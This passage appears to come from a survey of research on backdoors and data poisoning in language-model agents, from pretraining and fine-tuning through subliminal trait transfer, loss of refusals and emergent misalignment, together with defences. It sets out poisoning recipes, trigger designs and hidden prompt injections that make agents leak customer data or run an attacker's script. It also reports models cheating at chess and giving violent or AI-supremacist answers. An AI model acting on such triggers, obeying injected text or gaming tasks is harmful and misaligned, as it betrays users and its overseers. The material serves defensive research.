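The best-known early result is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into Anthropic models. One backdoor made the model write vulnerable code when a trigger was present. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard safety training, including reinforcement learning, and were more persistent in larger models. But Hubinger and colleagues planted them after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data. An outsider who can only post on the web could not do this.

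Zhang and colleagues tested what such an outsider could do. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the models produce gibberish on a trigger, another made them repeat the private prompt on a trigger, and the third biased them generally toward one product or false claim. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to switch off refusals, did not make the models measurably less safe, contrary to what *Sleeper Agents* had suggested. This is probably because safety training directly teaches models to refuse harmful requests but does not teach them to avoid producing gibberish after a strange phrase.

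An appendix experiment by Souly and colleagues fits this explanation. They used German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and trained their poisoned models to answer German questions in English. The language-switching backdoor in Pythia almost disappeared, and the success rate of the one in GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 30% after at most 100 such examples. But the defender knew which behaviour to train against, and a developer who does not suspect a backdoor would not know to write these examples.

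Later training can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to consult an attacker-controlled tool. After fine-tuning, the models did so at most 0.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning with clean tasks and an uncompromised scorer then raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on held-out inputs. The attacker's tool can return correct answers, so consulting it earned a higher reward than the model's own attempts. Whether reinforcement learning removes a backdoor may therefore depend on whether the planted behaviour helps the model score well.

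### A pretraining backdoor in a command-line agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, combined these lines of work. They asked whether an outside attacker who can only add web text to the pretraining data can make a finished agent run a command that downloads and runs a script from an address the attacker controls. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so a fixed command in the weights gives lasting and flexible control.

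The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of FineWeb text with 0.1% poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent through supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks. For each main configuration, they trained three models with different random seeds.

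The experiment compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. Demonstration documents imitate a conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. Declaration documents state the link between the trigger and the command as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a changelog entry or a forum answer. Hu and colleagues also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on machines at the targeted company. They kept the test paths out of the poisoned documents, so the models had to recognise the pattern instead of recalling particular paths.

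Declaration worked much better than demonstration. With the path trigger at 4 billion parameters, its final Pass@32 was 92.7%, against 3.2% for demonstration. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a response, which later chat training overwrites, while declarations teach something more like a belief, which nothing in clean training contradicts. The table gives the average ASR for the declaration design after each stage.

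| Trigger | Model size | Pass@32 after pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single-sample rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
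| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The rates are mostly low after pretraining because the model has not yet learned the agent's conversation format. The backdoor emerges when supervised fine-tuning teaches the model that format. The two later stages have little effect on the rates.

The single-sample rates are better for judging the risk of any one request. Comparing them with Pass@32 also shows how the behaviour is distributed across prompts. If every prompt with the rare string had a 1.8% chance of producing the command, Pass@32 would be 1 − 0.982^32, or about 44%. The measured value was 10.5%, so the behaviour is concentrated in a minority of prompts, where it occurs in about one sample in six. A tester would therefore do better to vary the prompts than to run the same one many times, which would miss most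 of the risk.

Average success rose with model size for both triggers, but results varied widely between seeds. At 1.7 billion parameters, the final Pass@32 for the path trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The increase from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters is more certain, because even the weakest of the three larger models reached 87.9%.

Part of the gap between the path trigger's 92.7% and the rare string's 10.5% may come from the tasks used to test them. Hu and colleagues tested the path trigger on requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is fairly normal. They tested the rare string on unrelated shell tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything. In the controls, poisoned models produced the command in no samples on a standard set of shell requests, and in at most 0.06% on the rare-string tasks without the trigger. But Hu and colleagues report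 no matching test of setup requests with another company's name in the path, so the path backdoor may be less specific than these controls suggest.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoors. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they chose the right first word of a shell command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, and matched the whole reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%.

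### A constant count or a share of the data?

If an agent backdoor needs a constant number of poisoned documents, as the gibberish backdoor did, then larger training sets offer no protection. Hu and colleagues did additional runs with fewer poisoned documents, using the declaration design and a single seed for each run. These runs provide some evidence on whether the number is constant, but they do not settle it.

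With 250 poisoned documents, the malicious command never appeared after post-training in any of five runs. With 2,500, it appeared for at most 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the final Pass@32 was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. The smaller models trained on less data in these runs, so the poisoned shares were 0.07%, 0.025% and 0.01%. The three results should have been similar if the number of poisoned documents determined the backdoor's success, and highest for the smallest model if their share of the data did. Neither pattern appeared. However, these single runs are weak evidence, since changing only the seed moved the 4-billion-parameter result between 3.8% and 20.0% in the main experiment.

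The failure at 250 documents is consistent with Souly and colleagues' findings. Hu and colleagues' documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained roughly 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the earlier experiment. The behaviour was also more complicated than producing gibberish, and it had to survive post-training. The number of documents probably still has some effect, but the threshold for a useful agent backdoor appears to be far higher than 250.

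### What this implies for frontier models

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the models they tested, because the attack's success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. However, the trend covers less than a tenfold range of sizes, and every model in the main experiment was trained on the same amount of clean text. Frontier models have more parameters but also train on far more data, and the trend reflects only the effect of size.

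Larger models can also retain less poison after clean fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When the poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, its effect before fine-tuning was similar at most sizes. Clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Their poison was a general bias with no trigger, and their models were smaller, so this result is compatible with the finding that larger models retain more poison, but that finding does not hold in general.

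Commercial developers also post-train agents for much longer, and on many more tasks, than Hu and colleagues did. Their reinforcement learning took about nine hours on four processors, after four and a half days of pretraining on sixteen for the largest model. Longer training might gradually remove the backdoor, since running a stranger's script seldom helps to complete a task. But it might strengthen the backdoor if the attacker's script did something useful, as in the experiment by Lai and colleagues.

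Whether the attack is practical depends heavily on whether it requires a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. In the main experiment, 0.1% of the data came to about 500,000 documents. Suppose a frontier model trains on 10 trillion tokens. If the number matters, an attacker would still need 500,000 documents. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, this means trying nearly 400 million random pages, or about 13 million pages with comment sections, which is perhaps possible for a well-funded spam operation. If the share matters, the attacker would need 50 million documents and a hundred times as many attempts, which is hard to imagine through comments alone. Both estimates assume that a comment works as well as a separate document, which nobody has tested for agent backdoors.

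The *Gaperon* models provide some evidence from training on a realistic amount of data. They were trained on trillions of tokens, with 25,600 poisoned samples per trigger, each appearing once. Although this is a tiny share of the data, the French trigger works almost every time in the 8-billion-parameter model. The result supports the constant-count view for simple backdoors, but it is weaker evidence about commands because switching language is an easy behaviour to learn.

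A cautious operator should therefore treat a pretraining backdoor in a frontier agent as possible, though no published experiment has demonstrated one. More deliberate tests by developers would help. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open multilingual models, describes planting a very small number of harmless poisoned examples in a real pretraining run to study whether they survive post-training. If large commercial developers did the same and published the results, outsiders would no longer have to extrapolate from models with 4 billion parameters.

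### Filtering the data

Developers can remove poison before training if they can recognise it. Crude attacks that use random tokens are fairly easy to catch because they look nothing like normal text. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this removes gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims about the world that they had planted, because a faithful rewrite keeps a page's claims. The declaration documents are more like the false claims than the gibberish, since they contain no chat transcript for a filter to match and, with the path trigger, no strange string.

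A constant count would also make filtering difficult. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and an attacker gets 2,500 into the crawl, the filter must catch more than 90% of them. At 25,000, it must catch more than 99%. Few filters catch that much text written to evade them, and a stricter filter also discards more legitimate pages.

Quality filters may help an attacker. The *Gaperon* report tested a classifier that many developers use to select good web text and found that it ranked questions from two standard benchmarks in the top 5% of documents. Keeping only the top 5% makes such documents about 20 times as common in the training set. Poisoned text written in a style that the classifier scores highly would presumably become more common in the same way.

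Graf and colleagues propose defenses based on where text came from instead of how it reads. A developer could strip comments from pages or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from successive crawls to find text that users have added. Websites could require accounts and limit how fast people post. These measures would reduce poisoning through comments, but an attacker can also publish whole websites or buy expired domains that a training set still lists as sources.

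With a fully open model such as Olmo, an operator can at least search the training data after an incident for the command the agent tried to run, but publishing the data and filters also lets attackers study them. Most other models, including most open-weight ones, have secret training data. Hu and colleagues therefore consider checks on the agent's actions the more practical defence. Whatever the trigger, the attack works only if the agent runs a command, which a sandbox or a person can stop.

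## Backdoors planted through agent fine-tuning

An attacker who can tamper with an agent's fine-tuning data needs far fewer poisoned examples than one who can only post text on the web. Fine-tuning sets are small, and they teach the model directly which tool to call and when. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) added 100 poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones, and the resulting customer-service agent leaked customers' details in 97% of tasks. Souly and colleagues needed a similarly small number of poisoned examples to backdoor a chat model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

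### Where the training examples come from

Developers fine-tune agents on traces, also called trajectories, which are recorded sequences of tool calls and results. Some are human demonstrations, which developers record in-house, buy from vendors or download from public collections.

Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly record a stronger model, the teacher, doing the tasks and train a smaller model, the student, on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues used one such method, NNetNav, for web agents. Hundreds of copies of a model, each with a different persona, explore websites for up to 40 steps. Every four steps, another copy writes a goal that would explain what the explorer has done so far. A further copy scores whether the trace makes sense as an attempt at that goal. The software keeps the traces with high scores, and no one has to read them.

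Agents also practise through reinforcement learning in live websites or software.

Annotators, vendors and anyone who uploads to a public collection can tamper with demonstrations. Teacher-generated traces depend on every website and tool the teacher uses, so anyone who owns a page or can comment on it can influence what the teacher does. The same people can influence what an agent sees during live practice. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds attackers who supply the starting weights. Managed fine-tuning changes these risks little, because the operator still chooses the file it uploads and is usually the only party that knows where the traces came from.

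### Poisoned demonstrations

Boisvert and colleagues tested three ways an attacker could get a backdoor into an agent: poisoned demonstrations, a base model that already has a backdoor, and a poisoned environment. They used two benchmarks, τ-Bench and WebArena-Lite. In τ-Bench, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline by calling the company's tools. WebArena-Lite has 165 web tasks, such as finding an order in a shop's administration pages. In nearly all the tests, the harmful action was to send the user's data or goal to an attacker's server. The table gives the main results.

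| Route | Test and model | Poisoned share | ASR | Task success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | τ-Bench retail, Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 99.7% | 35.4% | 41.7% after clean fine-tuning |
| Demonstrations | WebArena-Lite, Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 100% | 17.0% | 0.6% without fine-tuning |
| Backdoored base model | τ-Bench airline, Qwen2.5-7B | 50%, then 1,000 clean samples | 100% | 17.3% | 12.0% without fine-tuning |
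| Environment | τ-Bench retail, Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 100% | 43.8% | 41.7% after clean fine-tuning |
| Environment | WebArena-Lite, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3% | 91.7% | 16.3% | 0.6% without fine-tuning |

The researchers poisoned the τ-Bench demonstrations by putting a harmless-looking privacy notice into a tool's result and following it with a call that sent the customer's record to an outside address. In web pages, they hid the trigger in an element that people cannot see but the agent reads.

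The attack had a sharp threshold. On τ-Bench, the attack success rate was 0% with 40 poisoned samples, 1% with 80, and 97% with 100. The exact threshold probably varies between training runs. On web tasks, the backdoor first appeared at 225 poisoned samples, and the attack success rate was 99.1% at 454, or 1% of the data.

Larger models were not more resistant to the backdoor. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was 47% for a 3-billion-parameter model and above 99% for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. The wording of the trigger mattered more than model size. On web tasks with the same share of poisoned data, a 100-token trigger in ordinary prose worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for one made of random identifiers.

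Boisvert and colleagues say that poisoned models perform ordinary tasks as well as clean ones. Poisoning may reduce performance slightly, since the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model scored about six points lower than the clean one on τ-Bench, though the difference is less than two standard errors. But the same model scored only 22.6% before any fine-tuning, so an operator who bought the poisoned data would see a large improvement and have little reason to suspect anything.

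The researchers also screened the training data with four guardrail models, classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. The best of them caught 7.8% of the poisoned samples, but it also flagged 51.8% of the clean τ-Bench samples because customer-service records are full of addresses and card numbers. The ASR stayed at 100% on τ-Bench and around 94% to 95% on the web even when two guardrails checked the agent's observations and actions as it worked.

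### A base model that already has a backdoor

A developer may fine-tune a compromised model on clean data. To test whether a backdoor survives this, Boisvert and colleagues further trained models they had heavily poisoned, using only clean samples. On τ-Bench, the attack success rate remained above 90% after as many as 5,000 samples. On WebArena-Lite, it remained at 100%, even though the clean data came from the same collection as the poisoned data. Task success rose at first, so the models did learn from the clean data, but the training didn't remove the backdoor.

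This was a hard case for the defender because half of the original τ-Bench training data was poisoned. The clean training that updated all the weights was also gentle, with a learning rate one-tenth of that used to plant the backdoor. However, the backdoor also survived at the higher rate when the researchers trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights.

*Watch the Weights*, a published detection method, compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions of change, and raises an alarm when an input activates those directions unusually strongly. When tested, it caught every attack but also flagged 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all of the harmless web tasks. The method needs examples of normal use for calibration, and the available examples did not resemble the test tasks closely enough.

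### A poisoned environment

The third route requires no access to the dataset or the model. The attacker plants a prompt injection in a website or tool that the teacher will use while collecting traces. If the teacher follows the injected instructions and still completes its task, the developer's software records the run as a good example.

On τ-Bench, a tool that appeared to log compliance checks returned instructions to leak the customer's details. The resulting training set contained 200 poisoned samples out of 4,000. On the web, hidden text contained instructions for AI agents to register their goal at an outside address before continuing. This produced 1,242 poisoned samples in a training set of about 54,000. The web samples had passed NNetNav's checks on whether each trace made sense.

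In these tests, the trigger was the injected instruction itself, so the attacker had to show the agent the full instruction, as in any prompt injection. But fine-tuning made the attack much more reliable. It raised the rate at which the student models obeyed the instruction from 17% to 100% on τ-Bench and from 41% to 91.7% on the web.

The guardrail AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned web samples with no false alarms, but only 9.7% of those on τ-Bench. The guardrail with the best detection rate on τ-Bench caught 20.8%, but it also flagged half of the clean data. While the finished agents were running, the two guardrails left the attack success rate at 100% on τ-Bench and at 85% to 93% on the web.

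### One bad call in a successful task

An agent's backdoor can be harder to notice than a chatbot's because it may act through a single tool call in the middle of a long job, rather than in text that somebody reads. In one poisoned trace from *Malice in Agentland*, a customer contacts a shop and ends up exchanging a jigsaw puzzle for a smaller one. Partway through, the agent sends the customer's name, address, email and payment details to an outside server. It then completes the exchange and reports a refund of $7.98. The customer is satisfied and the benchmark counts the task as a success. The leak is visible only in the log of tool calls.

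The same problem weakens reinforcement learning as a remedy. Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned τ-Bench model further on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, and a leak would not have reduced the reward even if it had. Backdoors that interrupt the task are easier to notice. When the researchers trained a web agent to go to the attacker's site instead of leaking data, it did so in 69% of tasks but completed only 5% of them.

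Coding agents can do more damage. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) studies an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it for others to use. Depending on the version, the trigger made the agent delete its working folder, leak the user's commands or open the machine to remote control. After a short round of reinforcement learning, the smaller of the paper's two backdoored models scored 35.6% on a benchmark of terminal tasks, compared with 31.0% for the original model, so someone choosing between them on that benchmark would pick the backdoored one. Its attack success rate was 96.2%.

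But planting this backdoor took much more poisoned data. On unfamiliar code repositories, the ASR was zero when there was at most one poisoned trace for every ten clean ones. It rose to between 33% and 63% with one for every four, and to between 84% and 95% with one for every two. The tasks in *Malice in Agentland* mostly resembled the training data, which may explain much of the difference. When Boisvert and colleagues trained models on shop tasks, 5% of them poisoned, and tested them on airline tasks, the ASR was 82% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1% for the 3-billion-parameter one. A few hundred poisoned examples are therefore a serious threat to an agent that does one kind of job, but may not be enough to plant a backdoor that works on every kind of task.

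### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can change a model's behaviour even when every example looks harmless, so filters that look for harmful examples can miss it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded answers containing anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this student model tended to name the same one as the teacher.

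The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model. A GPT-4.1 teacher did not pass its preference to a Qwen student, for example. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason, which a simplified version can illustrate. Suppose the student starts with weights w and the teacher has weights w + d, where d is a small change. Let J be the matrix describing how the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jd. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between that movement and d is

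d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the training text is about. This argument holds only if both models share the starting point w. Even then, a particular trait may not transfer, because d contains many other changes.

Later experiments gave mixed results on how strict the condition is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer between small models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, but it was much weaker. With the same Pythia model as teacher and student, 97% of runs beat every control, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights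 and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of runs did, by a median of 0.8 points.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*) found that it depended on adapter size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. In one case, the student named wolves in 50% of answers under the system prompt used in training but 13% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 9%. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a small model, so the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is probably too strong.

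Teacher models can also pass on traits that are more worrying in agents than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained students on number sequences it generated. The students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none of those with male names. Another teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Students trained only on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Both results relied on training the students to match the teacher's token probabilities. When students had only the teacher's written output, the French backdoor needed 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000 and worked at most 17.0% of the time.

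Using a different base model from the teacher's gives less protection when the training data is ordinary text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model that secretly favoured a person, country or religion write short answers to everyday questions, then removed every visible reference to the favoured subject. The preference still passed between different model families. It survived 11 defences, including paraphrasing every answer and filtering by a model that had been told exactly how the attack worked. None of the main filters caught more than 6% of the samples. However, most of these datasets were entirely poisoned, and the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. An outsider who contributes a small part of a large dataset would probably achieve much less.

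A hidden trait can spread even without any text from the teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), students trained on their own outputs, scored by another model, and picked up the scoring model's trait in 17 of 48 settings. Repeated copying does not seem to strengthen such traits. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through successive generations of models and found that the traits generally weakened or held steady.

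Filtering synthetic data can still remove openly malicious tool calls, but developers cannot conclude from clean-looking data that the teacher model was sound, so it makes more sense to vet the teacher. Particular care is needed when a model is trained on traces from a fine-tuned version of the same model, because transfer is strongest in that case.

### Defences from collection to retraining

An operator can start by recording the source of every trace, including the person or model that produced it and each website and tool involved. If a site later turns out to be hostile, the operator can delete the traces that touched it. Without such records, an operator in the web experiment would have to discard all 54,000 samples or trust a filter to find the 1,242 bad ones. But the records show only where a trace came from, and a trace collected in a poisoned environment still comes from the operator's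 own teacher, so its source looks trustworthy. Boisvert and colleagues leave better checks on collection environments to future research, and they did not measure how well source records work.

The thresholds above indicate how many poisoned samples a filter must catch. It must catch 60% to cut the τ-Bench samples from 200 to 80, where the attack barely worked, and 82% to cut the web samples from 1,242 to 225. The best guardrails caught 20.8% and 69.3%, respectively. These targets are rough because the thresholds come from the experiments with poisoned demonstrations, which used different triggers. A simple rule might do better than a general safety classifier. The operator could list every address that receives data in the traces and reject any trace containing an unexpected one. This would catch the leaks in *Malice in Agentland*, but not a leak through an approved email tool.

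After training, the operator can replay samples held out from the training set through the original and fine-tuned models and examine any tool call that only the fine-tuned one makes. If 2.3% of the collected samples contain a trigger, a random 200 held-out samples include at least one with probability 1 − 0.977^200, or about 99%. At 0.5%, the chance falls to about 63%. This test cannot find a trigger that came with the base model and appears nowhere in the operator's data.

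*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. The paper found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner therefore gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples its output under 510 settings. It looks for recurring strings, then checks which of them change the model's internal activity in the way a trigger does. It does not need to recover the whole trigger, because fragments often work. In one very small model, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The scanner recovered working triggers in several kinds of model, but the main tests used backdoors that produced a fixed sentence or insecure code, not tool calls. The scanner might miss a trigger such as "any female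 name", which has no single recurring string.

Tests should also use the same agent software as the real deployment, because a backdoor can depend on a particular tool. One that Syros and colleagues made had an ASR of 95% in the larger model with the tool available and zero without it. Their backdoors also relied on the models mentioning the trigger in their written reasoning. When the researchers left this out of the training, the ASR on unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% or less. Monitoring that reasoning could therefore expose a similar backdoor, although Syros and colleagues cite other work in which the reasoning looks harmless.

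The last defence is retraining. Ordinary clean data did little in *Malice in Agentland*, but a two-step method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) worked better. The defender plants a second backdoor, with a known trigger, in the compromised model, then trains the model to carry on with its task when that trigger appears. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the unknown ones. In some of the other cases, the unknown trigger set off the second backdoor's action instead. The further training then brought the unknown backdoor's ASR below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.

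These experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model and backdoors that the researchers had planted themselves. When a model contained several backdoors, planting another erased only about 36% of them. A defender who does not know the trigger for the original backdoor also has no direct way to tell whether it has been erased. Li and colleagues found more generally that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stop attacks from another stage.

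If the poison came in through the operator's own data, the most reliable remedy is to fine-tune the original weights again without the suspect traces, because those weights never learned the backdoor. A self-hosting operator can do this if it has kept the original weights and good records of where its training data came from. A customer of a managed service can do it only while the provider still offers both the base model and fine-tuning, and must rely on the provider for any scan of the weights.

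## How fine-tuning weakens safety training, and what hosted services check

Fine-tuning can make an agent less safe even if nobody has poisoned the data. Some customers deliberately train a model until it stops refusing harmful requests, but honest customers can also make a model less safe by accident while teaching it an ordinary task. Training on a narrow task can also cause broad misbehaviour. For example, a model trained only to write insecure code may start giving violent advice, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

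When fine-tuning makes a model refuse less often, it matters for agents as well as chatbots. A hostile instruction in a README file sometimes fails because the model refuses to follow it, so an agent that refuses less will probably follow more such instructions.

### Why new training can undo refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights w to make the customer's example answers more probable. For prompts x and answers y, it minimises the loss

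L(w) = −Σ log p(y | x; w)

Nothing in this formula protects refusals. Suppose R(w) measures how strongly the model tends to refuse harmful requests. One small training step moves the weights by −η∇L, where η is the step size and ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The step changes R by about

−η ∇R · ∇L

If the two gradients overlap, the step that improves task performance also weakens refusals, and nothing in the training objective pushes later steps to restore them. Examples in which the assistant always does what the user asks may well have this effect. A developer can counter it by adding examples of proper refusals and minimising L + λS instead of L, where S is the loss on those examples and λ sets their weight.

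Refusals also seem to depend on a small part of what the model has learned. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) largely controls whether it refuses. Training can therefore disturb refusals without changing much else, so the model may still do well on ordinary benchmarks.

### Removing refusals on purpose and by accident

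The first well-known demonstrations date from 2023. Qi and colleagues, from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), ten training examples costing less than $0.20 were enough to break the model's safeguards. It then complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including some for malware. Fine-tuning on popular harmless datasets also weakened its safety to some extent.

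Li and colleagues ran newer tests for their 2026 survey, using the same evaluation methods on several small open-weight models. The table shows how often two of these models refused harmful requests.

| Training data | Model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmless examples, in a deliberate attack | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 74% | 6% |
| 10 harmless examples, in a deliberate attack | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 100% | 22% |
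| 5,000 examples, 250 of them harmful | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 82% | 4% |
| 5,000 examples, 250 of them harmful | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 100% | 6% |
| 5,000 ordinary harmless examples | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 82% | 95% |
| 5,000 ordinary harmless examples | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 100% | 99% |

The test counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". A confused or useless answer without such a phrase counted as compliance, so the damaged models were probably less helpful to a criminal than the figures suggest. Llama's starting rate also differed between the two sets of test requests.

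The last two rows show a null result, which is reassuring for honest customers, but they come from one dataset and one ordinary training configuration. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, found that harmless fine-tuning made models more compliant with harmful requests. They tried 40 training configurations for each model and kept the most harmful result that left the model's general ability largely intact. Their result shows how badly honest training can go with unlucky settings, while Li and colleagues' result is closer to a typical case.

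Fine-tuning can affect safety differently even between runs that look identical. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints made from two base models and two datasets. Measured safety shifted, often substantially, with the random seed used in training, the content of the training data and the amount of randomness in sampling. One test that finds no damage after one training run is therefore limited evidence that fine-tuning did not weaken safety. Operators can learn more by sampling several answers to each harmful request, comparing them with the original model's answers, and repeating the comparison after every retraining.

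### Emergent misalignment

Researchers first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025, and *Nature* published an expanded account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers recommended hiring a hitman or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same kind of training.

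The researchers also trained comparison models on three other kinds of data: secure code, harmful requests with compliant answers, and the same insecure code explicitly requested by users, for example for teaching. None became misaligned in a similar way. Betley and colleagues infer that the misalignment comes from the intent the answers seem to show, since giving someone code with a hidden flaw suggests malice, while supplying a requested example does not.

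Emergent misalignment is therefore different from the loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests, whereas those trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A model that volunteers dangerous advice to innocent users could pass a safety test that only counts refusals.

Betley and colleagues found that the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers more often when asked to reply in JSON, a structured data format, or in a Python template than in ordinary prose. Agents write a lot of code and often use JSON for tool calls, so a conversational test may understate the problem. The researchers also produced a backdoored version that misbehaved only when a trigger appeared.

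An ordinary company codebase probably contains too little insecure code to cause emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues in which it appeared only when at least 75% of the examples contained insecure code. The threshold may differ for other models and other kinds of bad data.

### Explanations and measurements

The best-developed explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a "persona" that the model already learned in pretraining. Text on the internet includes many malicious characters, and writing deliberately flawed code fits one of them. Researchers can look for such a persona by running a model under an evil system prompt and a kind one, averaging the activations in each case, and subtracting:

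v = average(h under the evil prompt) − average(h under the kind prompt)

Adding or subtracting this persona vector v changes how misaligned a fine-tuned model becomes. Wang and colleagues separately identified a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthens this feature, and unrelated questions then activate it. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation, but they do not show that the persona is the whole cause.

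In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) describe two other explanations, one based on the intent or context that the data implies and the other on the training process. They argue that nobody can yet choose between the three explanations because each is based on different data, models and training methods. The persona and intent explanations may also be compatible, since the apparent intent could determine which persona the model adopts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects more broadly that existing explanations rely on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals.

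The outcome seems to depend partly on the model before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict a model's alignment scores on particular questions from its activations on those questions before the narrow training. They also varied the training schedule but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. If prediction from activations proves reliable, a developer could use it to choose which questions to test first.

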